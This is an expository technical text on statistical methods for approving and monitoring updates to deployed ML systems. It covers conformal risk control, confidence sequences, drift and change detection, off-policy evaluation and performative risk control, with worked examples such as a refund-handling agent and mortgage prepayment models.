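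Confidence sequences and conformal sets also describe different things. *COINS* (2026) notes that confidence sequences usually estimate an unknown parameter as data accumulate, while its conformal method predicts a single outcome. For example, an interval for a model's error rate doesn't identify which department should handle the next request.

Adaptive clinical trials and conformal methods share some mathematics. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) derives confidence sequences from e-processes to report treatment effects at every interim look. *COINS* recovers its prediction sets from an e-process in the same way. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* uses e-values to find where a valid conformal rule is more cautious than necessary.

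### Controlled risk and regressions

None of the conformal guarantees above rules out a regression. Suppose the limit is 10%, the incumbent errs on 2% of requests, and the candidate errs on 9%. The candidate meets the limit, although Δ is 7 points and customers will see 4.5 times as many errors.

Recalibration can also hide the fact that an update made the model worse. Conformal risk control picks the least cautious threshold that satisfies the limit, so a good model and a poor one can both end up with a loss of about 10%. The poor model satisfies the limit by listing more departments or sending more requests to human staff. A team that tracks only the error rate will miss this, so it should also measure the length of the lists or the number of requests sent to staff.

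To control both the absolute risk and the regression, the developer can calibrate twice on the same cases. The first calibration limits the candidate's loss to r, as before. The second uses the difference

D_i(c) = candidate's loss on case i at threshold c − incumbent's loss on case i.

The incumbent's threshold stays fixed, so D_i(c) never rises as the candidate becomes more cautious. The theorem of Angelopoulos and colleagues permits negative losses, so conformal risk control can limit the expected difference to the tolerance ε. The most cautious setting must always satisfy the tolerance, as listing every department does. The developer then deploys the candidate with the more cautious of the two thresholds, which satisfies both limits on average. With 99 cases and a tolerance of 1 point, the second calibration requires the candidate to make no more errors on those cases than the incumbent.

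The Beta(90, 10) example shows why an average guarantee is too weak for most release decisions. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that Learn then Test can control several risks together. A setting passes only if the tests reject both "the risk is above r" and "Δ is above ε". As with slices, each test can use the full α.

If every version satisfies the absolute limit, bio-creep cannot take the risk past 10%. It could still raise the risk gradually from 2% to 10%, so the team also needs to test against an anchor.

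The anytime-valid guarantees hold at every size of the calibration set, but only for one fixed version of the system. Hultberg and colleagues leave model updates to future work. Each new version needs its own calibration and its own share of the error budget δ. If δ is 10% and the kth version receives δ/[k(k + 1)], then at a 10% risk limit the first version needs 66 cases to get an informative threshold, and the hundredth needs 225. The team can calibrate a new version on old labelled cases only if those cases are still fresh data for that version.

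## Monitoring after release

A version can get worse without any update. Feng trained a model on Yelp reviews from January 2008 to predict star ratings from the text, then left it unchanged. Its average error rose from 0.85 stars to 1.15 over the following decade. A gate cannot prevent this, because its result applies only to the kind of cases used in the test. The system's own behavior causes some changes in the cases, but many have outside causes, such as a new product or a flu season. To notice these changes, a team has to keep comparing the deployed version's risk with its risk at release.

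### Harmful and harmless shifts

The monitor of Podkopaev and Ramdas makes this comparison with two confidence bounds:

1. Before release, compute an upper bound U on the old risk from labelled test cases, with error probability δ/2.
2. After release, compute a lower bound L on the risk from the labelled cases so far, using a confidence sequence with error probability δ/2.
3. Raise an alarm as soon as L exceeds U + ε.

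Suppose the risk has risen by no more than the tolerance ε. A false alarm can then happen only if U is below the old risk or L at some time exceeds the new risk. Each of these events has probability at most δ/2, so the probability of ever having a false alarm is at most δ.

The monitor uses only the losses, so it does not raise an alarm when the cases change but the losses do not. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean images of handwritten digits and then fed it distorted ones, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Some distortions were harmless. Moving and reshaping the digits was the only distortion that consistently did serious damage, although it looks the mildest to a person. In a test with photographs, only the heaviest of three levels of artificial fog consistently caused a significant loss.

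The size of the pre-release test set limits what the monitor can detect. In one simulation with 1,000 test cases, U was about 2.5 points above the measured risk, and the tolerance was 5 points. A rise of 6 points would usually not set off an alarm, however many cases arrived later. A team can avoid this problem by monitoring against a fixed limit, such as an error rate of 3%, instead of the old risk.

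Conformal test martingales are an alternative that reacts to any departure from exchangeability. For each new case, the method scores how well the model's prediction fits the correct answer and ranks this score among all scores so far. If the cases are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely, and a gambler cannot expect to profit by betting on low ranks. A large profit is therefore evidence that the data have changed.

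An alarm from a conformal test martingale is not evidence of harm. In the simulations of Podkopaev and Ramdas, these martingales behaved similarly during a slow harmless drift and a slow harmful one. They also did not react when a harmful shift was present from the first case, because the shifted cases were exchangeable with each other. Even when a sudden shift came after 100 normal cases and lowered accuracy by more than 10 points, only a small share of runs detected it. A martingale can also fall again after a shift, as the new data become part of the baseline against which the method ranks later cases. Conformal test martingales suit a team that wants to retrain whenever the data change, but monitoring the loss is better for finding out whether a system has become worse.

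### What the absence of an alarm means

As with alarm rules for releases, the guarantee limits only false alarms, so the absence of an alarm does not guarantee that the risk is under control. For example, a monitor that receives no labels never raises an alarm, even if every answer is wrong.

To show that the risk is acceptable, the team needs an upper confidence bound below the limit. Suppose the limit is 3%, the true error rate is 2%, and the confidence sequence extends three standard errors on each side of the observed rate. After 500 labelled cases with 10 errors, the range is about 0.1% to 3.9%. This includes the limit, so the team can neither raise an alarm nor certify that the risk is acceptable. After 10,000 cases with 200 errors, the range is 1.6% to 2.4%, so the team can certify that the error rate has been below 3%.

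That certificate concerns the past. If the risk varies, the team needs a confidence sequence that allows for changing means, and this covers only the running average

(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_t) / t,

where Rᵢ is the expected loss on the ith case after release. Podkopaev and Ramdas define their test for drifting data in these terms. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also compares the running average with the original risk plus a tolerance.

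When a monitor tracks the average error rate over all cases, a long good record can hide a sudden failure. Suppose the error rate is 2% for 10,000 cases and then jumps to 10%. After 1,000 more cases, the expected total is 300 errors in 11,000 cases, an average of about 2.7%. The average passes a 3% limit only after about 1,430 cases at the new rate, and its lower bound passes the limit after about 2,300. For the first 700 cases after the jump, the monitor would still correctly certify that the average is below 3%, although users are encountering errors five times as often as before.

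### Windows, restarts and change detectors

One could instead bet against the hypothesis that the error rate has never exceeded 3% at any moment. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) monitors the current risk in this way. Suppose a gambler uses the likelihood ratio for an error rate of 10% against 3%. An error multiplies the wealth by 3.33 and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.93. If the bet starts exactly at the jump, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 57 cases. But a gambler who has made the same bet since release has almost nothing left after 10,000 good cases and needs about 9,400 bad ones to recover. (The paper adjusts the size of the bet to the results so far, which avoids most of this loss.)

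Nobody knows in advance when the jump will come, so the gambler has to keep starting again. One way to do this is to pay in 1 unit before every case and bet the total. Without a harmful change, the expected total never exceeds the amount paid in. An alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold c, so the gambler must pay in at least c units on average before a false alarm. At 1 unit per case, that takes an average of at least c cases.

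This guarantee bounds the average time to a false alarm, also called the average run length. It is weaker than a 5% bound on ever raising a false alarm, since a monitor that runs long enough may raise one. The other main measure of a change detector is its detection delay, the number of cases between the change and the alarm. In the example, a threshold of 100,000 gives a delay of about 220 cases.

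The team can also discard old data at fixed intervals. If it starts a new test every 2,000 cases, it can keep the lifetime guarantee by giving the kth window an error probability of δ/[k(k + 1)]. In the example, the jump comes at the start of the sixth window, and the alarm follows after about 130 cases. If the jump had come in the middle of a window, the earlier good cases would have reduced the wealth, and the delay could have reached 1,160 cases.

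| Method | Limit on false alarms | Cases between the jump and the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Running average since release | at most a 5% chance of ever raising one | 2,300 |
| One fixed bet since release | at most a 5% chance of ever raising one | 9,400 |
| New test every 2,000 cases | at most a 5% chance of ever raising one | 130 to 1,160 |
| New unit paid in before every case | at least 100,000 cases on average before one | 220 |

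The betting rows assume the ideal bet for this jump. Short windows are much worse at detecting small changes. Even with the ideal bet, distinguishing an error rate of 3.5% from 3% takes about 7,300 cases, so a window of 2,000 will rarely reveal the difference. Windows also increase the number of labels needed for certificates. If the true error rate is 2%, the team needs about 1,800 labels in each window to certify a rate below 3%, and it must still assume that the rate did not change much within the window.

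Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, show that any confidence sequence can be used to detect changes. Their simpler method raises an alarm when the interval computed from all the data so far does not overlap an earlier one. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, but the detection delay grows roughly with the square root of the number of cases before the change. Their main method also computes a confidence sequence backwards from the newest case, and raises an alarm when the forward and backward intervals do not overlap. Its delay does not grow with the system's age, but it guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least about 1/(2α).

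Setting α to 0.001 would allow one false alarm every 500 cases on average, or two a day at a service that labels 1,000 cases daily. Setting α to 1 in 200,000 raises the average to about 100,000 cases, while the delay in detecting a real change grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. The delay depends much more on the size of the change, and roughly quadruples when the change is half as large.

The method works without a known value for the old risk, as long as there are enough cases from before the change to estimate it. If the change comes right after the first case, no method can detect it from the stream alone. Comparing the stream with test data from before release solves this.

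Accepting an occasional false alarm seems right for most monitors. A false alarm usually takes an engineer an hour or two to investigate, while a false approval gives users a worse version. If an alarm automatically shuts down a service that people depend on, a lifetime guarantee may be worth the longer delay.

### DISCERN when the data drift

A risk alarm does not show that the last update was a mistake, because the previous version might have failed on the new cases too. To find out, the team has to run both versions on current cases, as Balachandran's DISCERN does. If the cases become equally harder for both versions, Δ stays the same.

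If Δ drifts, DISCERN's confidence sequence covers a weighted average of Δ's past values. The weights are the stakes λ from the empirical-Bernstein formula, which shrink over time, so old cases count more than new ones. In the example of the jump from 2% to 10%, the weighted average would be about 2.4% after 1,000 cases at the higher rate, compared with 2.7% for the ordinary average.

Balachandran tested this sequence against the ordinary running average of Δ, which it is not guaranteed to cover. Its 95% range excluded the running average at some point in 6.4% of 715 streams with smooth drift and in 15.9% of 715 with sudden bursts. These percentages are not rates of undetected regressions.

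Balachandran then restarted the sequence every 2,000 cases, so that the target was each window's own average. The restarted sequence missed this average in 0.01% of windows with smooth drift and 6.5% with bursts. The unrestarted sequence had missed in 6.3% and 15.6% of the same streams, respectively. Comparing these rates makes restarting look better than it is, because each stream contained 20 windows. At 6.5% per window, the average stream with bursts had 1.3 misses. The remaining misses came from bursts shorter than a window. Restarting makes each verdict apply to recent cases, as a team deciding on a rollback needs, but an error probability of 5% per window provides no lifetime guarantee.

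### Monitoring without labels

Correct answers often arrive late. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and until then the monitors above have nothing to work with. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict which cases the main model gets badly wrong. They flag cases with a high predicted loss and use the inequality

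share with a high loss now ≥ share flagged now − share wrongly flagged at release.

Suppose that at release the second model flagged 10% of cases, and that 2% of all cases were wrongly flagged. If it now flags 25%, at least 23% should have a high loss, before allowing for sampling error. This guarantee assumes that wrong flags have not become more common, which the team cannot check without labels. If wrong flags now make up 15% of all cases, the true share of high-loss cases could still be 10%, and the alarm would be false. Amoukou and colleagues found that realistic shifts violated this assumption only slightly.

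They created shifts by withholding some groups of cases from training and then gradually bringing them back. A more sensitive version of their test detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Monitoring the average predicted loss detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. They also trained models to predict incomes from one US state's 2014 census data and applied them to other states and years. On this data, their test detected only 48% of harmful shifts, though just 1.9% of its alarms were false.

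Label-free monitoring cannot detect some failures. If a tax rule changes, for example, the same questions may have new correct answers. The requests look the same as before, so the second model flags the same share of them and no alarm goes off. Label-free monitoring can give an early warning, but a team still needs some labels to know that its system works.

### Separating two kinds of change in credit risk

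Even with labels, a change in outcomes can have several explanations. When interest rates fall, more homeowners refinance and repay their mortgages early. A model of early repayment will then predict too few, although it may still rank the loans correctly. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, separates these two problems. Let θ be the model's predicted log-odds that a loan will be repaid early in a given month. Xu assumes that the true log-odds are

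a + bθ,

where the level a captures how common early repayment is that month and the slope b captures how strongly it depends on the model's score.

Suppose exactly one of two loans is repaid early. The odds that it is loan 1 and not loan 2 are

exp(a + bθ₁) / exp(a + bθ₂) = exp(b(θ₁ − θ₂)).

Once the number of early repayments in a month is known, the level cancels, and the probability that a particular set of loans was repaid early depends only on the slope. Xu's slope monitor uses this probability to place a bet each month and multiplies the results. If the alarm threshold for the product is 20, the monitor has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm that the slope has fallen below its limit. This assumes that loans are independent of each other, given the month's level.

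Xu applied the method to Freddie Mac mortgages, with a limit of 0.646 for the slope. In held-out data from 2016 to 2025, a separate monitor of the level raised an alarm in January 2018, both for a model retrained every year and for one left unchanged since 2015. The slope monitor raised no alarms. This suggests that the predicted number of early repayments needed correcting, but the scores remained useful.

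A change detector signalled a fall in the unchanged model's slope in April 2018 and a rise in the retrained model's slope in August 2019. Its guarantee is weak, because it only requires the average time to a false alarm to be at least 20 months. But in simulations with a constant slope of 0.759 over the same 116 months, it raised a false alarm in only about 2% of runs for the unchanged model and 4% for the retrained one, so the changes were probably real. A slope can fall and still be within the tolerance. The unchanged model's estimated slope for the whole period was 0.760, with a range of 0.740 to 0.778, well above the limit. However, that range assumes a constant slope, so it does not guarantee that the slope was still above the limit at the end of the period.

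Ignoring changes in level slows detection. Xu also simulated a fall in the slope from 1 to 0.55 over a year, with 4,000 loans a month. A restarted version of the slope monitor detected it after a median of 45 months. A standard detector took 16 months, but it also raised an alarm in 81% of runs with a large change in level and no change in slope. A lender that cannot wait nearly four years would do better with the faster detector, investigating the cause of each alarm.

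### Approving updates when the population changes

When a monitor shows that a version is getting worse, the team will want to replace it, but a gate's old test results may no longer apply. Feng's method, which lets the system decline to make a prediction and take a fixed penalty instead, still works if the population changes only gradually. Every possible version's risk in the new period must stay within a known amount V of its average risk over the last few periods. Within this limit, the changes may even depend on the method's decisions.

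The method does not choose an approval rule in advance. It runs several at once, ranging from approving every update to approving none and always declining. After each period, the method collects new labelled cases and multiplies the weight of each rule by

exp(−s × the rule's average loss),

where s controls how quickly the weights change. Rules that did badly lose influence. The system then combines the predictions of the versions that the rules favor, and declines more often if the rules favor declining. Each rule may use only versions whose upper confidence bound on recent risk is below the penalty plus a margin.

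The option to decline keeps the expected average risk within the penalty plus a chosen margin, provided V is not too large. In four simulated settings with 50 periods each, Feng's method with 12 rules did about as well as, or better than, the best of four fixed rules. In one setting, the population shifted whenever a test-based rule approved an update. That rule did badly, and Feng's method learned to decline more often.

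On ten years of intensive-care records, a model for predicting deaths that was never updated saw its risk rise from 0.08 to 0.10. Feng's method kept the average risk at about 0.08. Approving every retrained model would have done slightly better, at 0.075, but would have given no protection against a bad update.

The method handles a changing population but doesn't bound the probability of a bad approval. It may use a poor version for a while, as long as the average over all periods stays low enough. The bound on that average can also be loose. In one of Feng's examples, with ten rules, 50 periods and a penalty of 0.15, the bound is 0.30, twice the average from never making a prediction. The team must also know V and obtain correct labels from the current population in every period.

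## When a system changes the data on which it is judged

Outside events change the cases that a system meets, but the system also changes them by acting differently. Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent either passes a request to a clerk (action A), which ends in an error 1% of the time, or settles it alone (action B), which ends in an error 50% of the time. The incumbent takes action A for 99% of requests and action B for 1%, so its risk is

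0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 50% = 1.5%.

The candidate takes each action half the time, so its risk is

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 50% = 25.5%.

The risk difference Δ is 24 points, although the customers, their requests and the error rate of each action are the same as before.

### Where the old evidence fails

Among 1,000 of the incumbent's cases, about 15 will be errors. If the shop applies conformal risk control to these 1,000 cases with a limit of 2%, the rule gives (15 + 1)/1,001, or 1.6%, so the current settings pass. With the same settings, the candidate would make errors on 25.5% of requests.

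The rank argument fails because it gives every case the same chance of being the new one. Take 99 of the incumbent's cases and the candidate's first case, and suppose that exactly one of the 100 involved action B. If the cases were exchangeable, the chance that this was the candidate's case would be 1%. But there are two ways to get exactly one B:

- The candidate took action B and the incumbent never did, with probability 0.5 × 0.99⁹⁹.
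- The candidate took action A and the incumbent took action B once, with probability 0.5 × 99 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹⁸.

These probabilities are equal, so the chance is 50%.

Testing the candidate on the incumbent's log can also mislead. The log records only what happened after the incumbent's action, so the shop might score the candidate on the requests for which both versions chose the same action. The candidate agrees with half of the incumbent's A decisions and half of its B decisions, so the mix of actions on these requests is still 99 to 1, and the candidate's measured error rate is 1.5%. Δ appears to be zero however many cases the log contains. The paired tests from earlier would still work if a reviewer could determine what would have happened after the other action, but often nobody can.

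### Randomly assigned users

A randomised test, such as a canary test, fixes this by giving each version its own group of users, so that each version produces its own cases. The difference between the groups' error rates is an unbiased estimate of Δ, and it includes indirect effects such as extra complaints after a wrong decision. The candidate's group also provides suitable data for calibrating it.

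The test detects a regression this large quickly. If the shop pairs users from the two groups and bets on the pairs in which only one user gets an error, the ideal stake produces an alarm at the 5% level after about 24 users per group. By then, about six of the candidate's users have received a wrong decision. If the errors were rarer and more serious, the shop might not want to expose anyone to an untested candidate.

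### Reweighting the incumbent's cases

The shop can avoid this exposure if it knows how likely each version is to take each action. It gives each logged case the weight

w = candidate's probability of the action / incumbent's probability of the action.

A case with action A gets a weight of 0.5/0.99, or 0.505, and a case with action B gets 0.5/0.01, or 50. The average weighted loss is then

0.99 × 0.505 × 1% + 0.01 × 50 × 50% = 25.5%,

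which is the candidate's true risk. Statisticians call these importance weights.

The estimate is correct on average but very imprecise, because it depends mostly on the few cases with action B. A common measure of how many cases a weighted sample is worth is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

By this measure, 1,000 of the incumbent's cases are as informative as about 40 of the candidate's. The plain weighted average is only as precise here as about 15 fresh cases, because most of the weighted errors come from action B. With 100 logged cases, there is a 37% chance that the incumbent never took action B. The estimated risk would then be about 0.5%, and the shop could not detect the danger from the estimate.

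The shop could make its log more useful by having the incumbent take action B more often. If it took B 10% of the time, the same 1,000 cases would be worth about 360, but the incumbent's own error rate would rise from 1.5% to 5.9%. If the incumbent never takes an action that the candidate may take, no weight can make up for the missing cases.

The problem is worse for tasks with several steps, because the weights multiply across steps. If each task involves two such choices, 1,000 logged tasks give less information than two tasks run by the candidate. Reweighting therefore works much better for systems that choose among a few actions than for agents that write long texts or carry out long tasks.

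### Betting on reweighted losses

Importance weights also work for e-processes. If e(a) is the error rate of action a, the expected weighted loss on the next case is

Σ p_old(a) × [p_new(a) / p_old(a)] × e(a) = Σ p_new(a) × e(a).

The incumbent's probabilities cancel, leaving the candidate's risk. This holds for each case given everything before it, so a game with weighted losses has the conditional mean that Ville's inequality requires. The shop must freeze the candidate and use only cases logged afterwards, because reweighting doesn't turn old cases into new data.

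Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, use this for what they call gated deployment. The candidate waits while the incumbent keeps running, and it takes over only when the incumbent's log shows that it is better. The bet uses the difference w × loss − loss, which has mean Δ. In the refund example, an error after action A contributes −0.495 and an error after action B contributes +49. Multiplying the wealth by

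1 + 0.7 × (w × loss − loss)

reduces it to 65% of its value after an error of the first kind and increases it 35-fold after one of the second kind. An alarm at the 5% level then takes an average of about 300 logged cases, compared with 48 users in the randomised test, but no user meets the candidate.

Approving a harmless candidate takes much longer. Suppose action B also has an error rate of 1%, and the shop wants to show that the candidate's risk is below 5%. The best bet takes about 120 cases from the candidate itself, but about 5,200 from the incumbent's log. A single error after action B in the log would have a weighted loss of 50, so the gambler can stake only a little on each case.

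That bet also requires a known maximum for the weights. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) avoids this requirement by reweighting successes instead of losses to get an upper bound on the risk. A weighted success is never negative, so a bet that successes are common cannot make the wealth negative, however large the weights are. In this example, however, using weighted successes alone would take about 85,000 cases. Karampatziakis and colleagues reduce the number of cases needed by also betting on the weights, which always have a mean of 1.

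Waudby-Smith and colleagues also let the incumbent change during the test. They weight each case based on the version that handled it, so a team can replace the incumbent and keep collecting evidence about a waiting candidate. They narrow the intervals by using a model to predict the outcomes, as Xu and colleagues do for conformal thresholds.

Karampatziakis and colleagues tested gated deployment with two classifiers of handwritten digits, treating each predicted digit as an action. They made the incumbent choose every digit at least 1% of the time, so no weight could exceed 100. The candidate was about 17 percentage points more accurate, and its confidence sequence showed an improvement at the 1% level after 657 logged cases. A randomized test needed 440 cases, 220 for each version. The difference was modest partly because both versions usually chose the same digit. The refund example is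 much less favorable to gated deployment, since the candidate often takes an action that the incumbent almost never takes.

### When the next version learns from earlier results

So far, the candidate's action probabilities have been fixed in advance. In practice, a team trains each version on the results of earlier ones, so the actions in later cases depend on the outcomes of earlier cases. This is feedback covariate shift, in which the mix of actions changes in response to the data but the relationship between an action and its outcome stays the same.

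For example, suppose the refund agent starts by taking action B 1% of the time. If its first request ends in a correct B decision, the next version takes action B half the time. Otherwise, nothing changes. After two requests, the shop knows that one was a correct A decision and the other a correct B decision, but not which came first. Leaving out the outcome probabilities, which are the same in both orders, the two possibilities are:

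- A then B, with probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099.
- B then A, with probability 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0050.

The B decision was therefore the later one with probability 66%, not 50%.

Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, turn this calculation into a general method. Let f be the joint probability density of the cases in a given order. For n old cases and one new case, the weight of case i is

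(sum of f over all orders that put case i last) / (sum of f over all orders).

This permutation weight is the probability that case i was the new one, given the set of cases but not their order. If all orders are equally likely, every weight is 1/(n + 1), as in ordinary conformal prediction. If one fixed version produced the old cases and another fixed version produced the new one, the weights are proportional to w. In the earlier example with 99 A decisions and one B decision, the B decision has a weight of 50% and each A decision has a weight of about 0.5%.

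A conformal method can set its threshold from weighted ranks. Its prediction sets then contain the correct answer with at least the chosen probability, on average, for any joint distribution with a density. But a team would need to know that density and calculate it for every possible order of the cases, and 100 cases have more than 10¹⁵⁷ orders. Prinster and colleagues therefore derive versions that need less computation, for systems whose action probabilities are known. In simulated protein design and in tasks where a model chose its own training data, these versions kept their coverage when existing methods did not.

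### Conformal policy control

Permutation weights can describe the risk of a given version, but using them to pick the boldest version that looks safe brings back the bias of choosing the best of many scores. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster et al., 2026) deals with this by making the choice part of the conformal calibration.

The method starts from a version whose risk is known to be within the limit r, such as a trusted incumbent, and moves as far towards the candidate as the data allow. For a cap M, the compromise version takes each action with a probability proportional to

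min(candidate's probability, M × incumbent's probability).

In the refund example, M = 0.505 gives the incumbent and M = 50 gives the candidate. To run a version in between, the shop draws an action from the candidate and sometimes rejects it and draws again. With M = 3.7, it would keep every A and about 7% of the Bs.

For losses between 0 and 1, let v₁, …, v_n be the weights of the old cases and v_max the largest weight that the new case could have, all scaled to add up to 1. The method raises M in small steps for as long as

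v₁ × loss₁ + … + v_n × loss_n + v_max ≤ r,

and it stops before the first failure. The last term counts the new case as a complete loss, as ordinary conformal risk control does.

Suppose the incumbent's log has 990 A decisions with ten errors and ten B decisions with five errors, and the limit is 5%. The rule allows a cap of about 3.7, so the new version takes action B for 6.8% of requests and has a true risk of 4.3%. If the shop had known the error rates, it could have allowed action B for 8.2% of requests.

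The guarantee is an average, however, and ten B decisions are very little evidence. If chance had produced three errors among them instead of five, the rule would have allowed 10.4%, for a true risk of 6.1%. Averaged over possible logs, the expected loss is at most

r + max(r, 1 − r) × η,

where η is the average relative change in the cap M when one case is replaced by another. With a limit of 5% and an η of 2%, this is 6.9%. The proof also requires exact permutation weights. Because these take too long to compute, Prinster and colleagues treat all the past versions as one average version, and the theorem does not cover this approximation.

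In tests on three data sets, a model repeatedly chose which records to learn from, and some records were off limits. The method kept the share of forbidden choices at the 20% limit. In some cases the model became more accurate than it did without control, perhaps because the forbidden records were less useful. In another test, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial problem modelled on protein design. Without control, the share of unusable sequences soon rose above 80%. Limits above 60% slightly improved the final results, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. Both experiments used artificial constraints, so they show that the method can control a known kind of shift, but not how well it would work in a real deployment.

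### A high-probability version

In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) aim for a high-probability guarantee for the version the team is about to deploy.

The first step is to approximate the permutation weights, using a table with a row for each version and a column for each case. Each entry is the probability that the version would have taken the action in that case. The rows and columns are then rescaled in turn until each adds up to 1, and the last row gives the approximate weights for the new version. This takes far less time than going through every order of the results, but the table contains only the versions that were deployed, not those that a different order would have produced.

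The second step protects against choosing a version whose risk has been underestimated. The method simulates random errors in the risk estimates and records the largest underestimate among all the versions. It repeats this many times and uses a high quantile of the recorded underestimates as a safety margin. A version qualifies only if its estimated risk plus this margin is within the limit. If none qualifies, the team deploys a known safe version.

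The guarantee is that the probability of exceeding the limit in a given round is at most δ as the number of rounds goes to infinity. It requires a fixed, finite set of versions to choose from, action probabilities that stay above some positive minimum, and a learning process that stabilizes. It does not bound the probability in any particular round, including the early rounds, when a new system has the least data and is most likely to make a mistake. It also does not bound the probability that the system exceeds the limit at least once in its lifetime.

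Guo and colleagues tested the method on breast cancer diagnosis, stock selection and safety questions for a language model. It had the lowest risk of the methods they compared and met its target in all three. The cancer experiment began with only 50 cases, half of them for calibration, and added 20 per round, so the method can work with small samples. But the language-model experiment used a sequence of versions chosen in advance, so it involved no feedback.

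### When the world responds

All the weights above assume that an action has the same consequences however often the system takes it. Suppose fraudsters notice that the shop's agent now settles half of all requests alone, and send it more false claims. If the error rate of action B rises from 50% to 70%, the candidate's risk is 35.5%, not the 25.5% estimated from the reweighted log. The incumbent's log contains no evidence of this increase because the agent settled fewer requests alone when the log was recorded. A randomised test on a few users would probably also miss it, since the fraudsters might not notice the change until after the full release.

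Performativity is the effect of a deployed system on the data it later meets. Waudby-Smith and colleagues rule it out by requiring that requests and outcomes not depend on the system's earlier actions. Without this condition, their intervals still describe how the candidate would have done at each step, given the incumbent's actions up to then, but not what would have happened if the candidate had been acting from the start.

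*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a borrower a higher interest rate because it predicts a high risk of default. The higher rate then makes default more likely. D(θ) denotes the distribution of cases that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its expected loss on D(θ), so changing the model changes both the predictions and the cases.

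Teams often respond to such changes by retraining on the latest data. Whether this settles down depends on how strongly the world responds. The distribution has sensitivity s if, for any two models,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ s × ‖θ − θ′‖,

where W is the smallest average distance that one must move the cases to turn one distribution into the other. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single model if

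s < γ/β.

Here γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum, and β is an upper limit on how quickly the loss's slope changes. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the final model by at most sβ/γ.

Suppose the shop forecasts the number of false claims per day and assigns staff to check for them, which deters some fraudsters. The actual number is 100 − 0.5 × the forecast. If the shop starts with a forecast of 50 and uses each result as its next forecast, it gets 75, 62.5, 68.8 and so on, approaching 66.7. Here s is 0.5, below the threshold γ/β, which is 1 for squared error. If each forecast claim deterred 1.5 claims, s would be above the threshold, and the forecasts would swing ever more widely: 50, 25, 62.5, 6.3, 90.6.

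The condition is easier to meet if only some of the cases respond to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if half the data always comes from a source the model does not affect, retraining can tolerate twice the sensitivity.

### A stable version can be a bad one

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model again. Such a model is the best one for its own data, but a different model, which would produce different data, could have a much lower risk on that data. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that a stable model can even have the highest performative risk of any model.

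For example, suppose a shop offers an amount θ of a new service. Its loss is θ²/2 − zθ, where the demand z depends on how much the shop offers, with z = 0.8θ. If the shop treats demand as fixed, the best amount to offer is z. It therefore cuts the service by a fifth each time it retrains, and the amount approaches zero. But its actual loss is θ²/2 − 0.8θ² = −0.3θ², so offering nothing is the worst choice. Retraining converges, in line with the theorem, because the sensitivity of 0.8 is below the threshold of 1. A team therefore can't treat convergence as evidence that the risk is acceptable.

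Above the threshold, a stable model may not exist. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) repeats an example in which the outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most one half, and 0 otherwise. Retraining on the latest outcome makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Even when a stable model exists, there may be no known efficient method for finding it.

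They avoid this by choosing at random among past versions. If the learning method does nearly as well over time as the best fixed model would have done on the same data, the mixture of its versions is approximately stable, however the world responds. Retraining on all past outcomes, not only the latest, meets this condition for many losses. In the example, it brings the predictions close to one half. But this result concerns only stability and does not bound the risk.

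### Performative risk control

To keep the risk below a limit, a team has to account for how a change will affect the data before deploying it. Sengupta does this for coding agents by widening the gate's confidence bounds according to the sensitivity. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea for a model with an adjustable threshold and proves that it works with a finite sample.

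Their method starts from a completely safe threshold and relaxes it in steps. At each step, it collects new cases under the current threshold c_old and looks for the least cautious threshold c_new that satisfies

R̂(c_new) + sampling margin + τ × (c_old − c_new) ≤ r.

R̂ is the average loss that the new threshold would have had on the cases just collected. The last term allows for how the new threshold may change the data. τ must be at least the sensitivity, which is the most the average loss can change per unit of change in the threshold. The process stops when the next step would be too small.

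The refund example shows the effect of the last term. Let x be the share of requests that the agent settles alone, and suppose the error rate of action B is 50% + 40% × x, so that it reaches 70% when x is one half. The limit is 5%, τ is 0.4, and there is no sampling error. Starting from the incumbent's 1%, the method raises x to 4.9%, then to 6.6%, 7.2% and 7.5%. It approaches 7.7%, where the risk is exactly 5%. With τ = 0, the first step would go straight to 8.1% and a risk of 5.2%. (The theorem itself starts from a threshold with no losses.)

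With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold in the series keeps the performative risk within the limit. The proof divides δ among the largest possible number of steps, then adds the possible sampling error and response at each step. It also shows that the final threshold is not much more cautious than necessary. The loss must never rise as the threshold becomes more cautious, and the team must be able to evaluate a new threshold on cases collected under the old one.

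The main difficulty is choosing τ. Li and colleagues suggest estimating it from knowledge of the field, but a team cannot measure how people will respond to a threshold it has never used. If τ is too small, the guarantee fails, and if it is very large, the steps become tiny and need more data.

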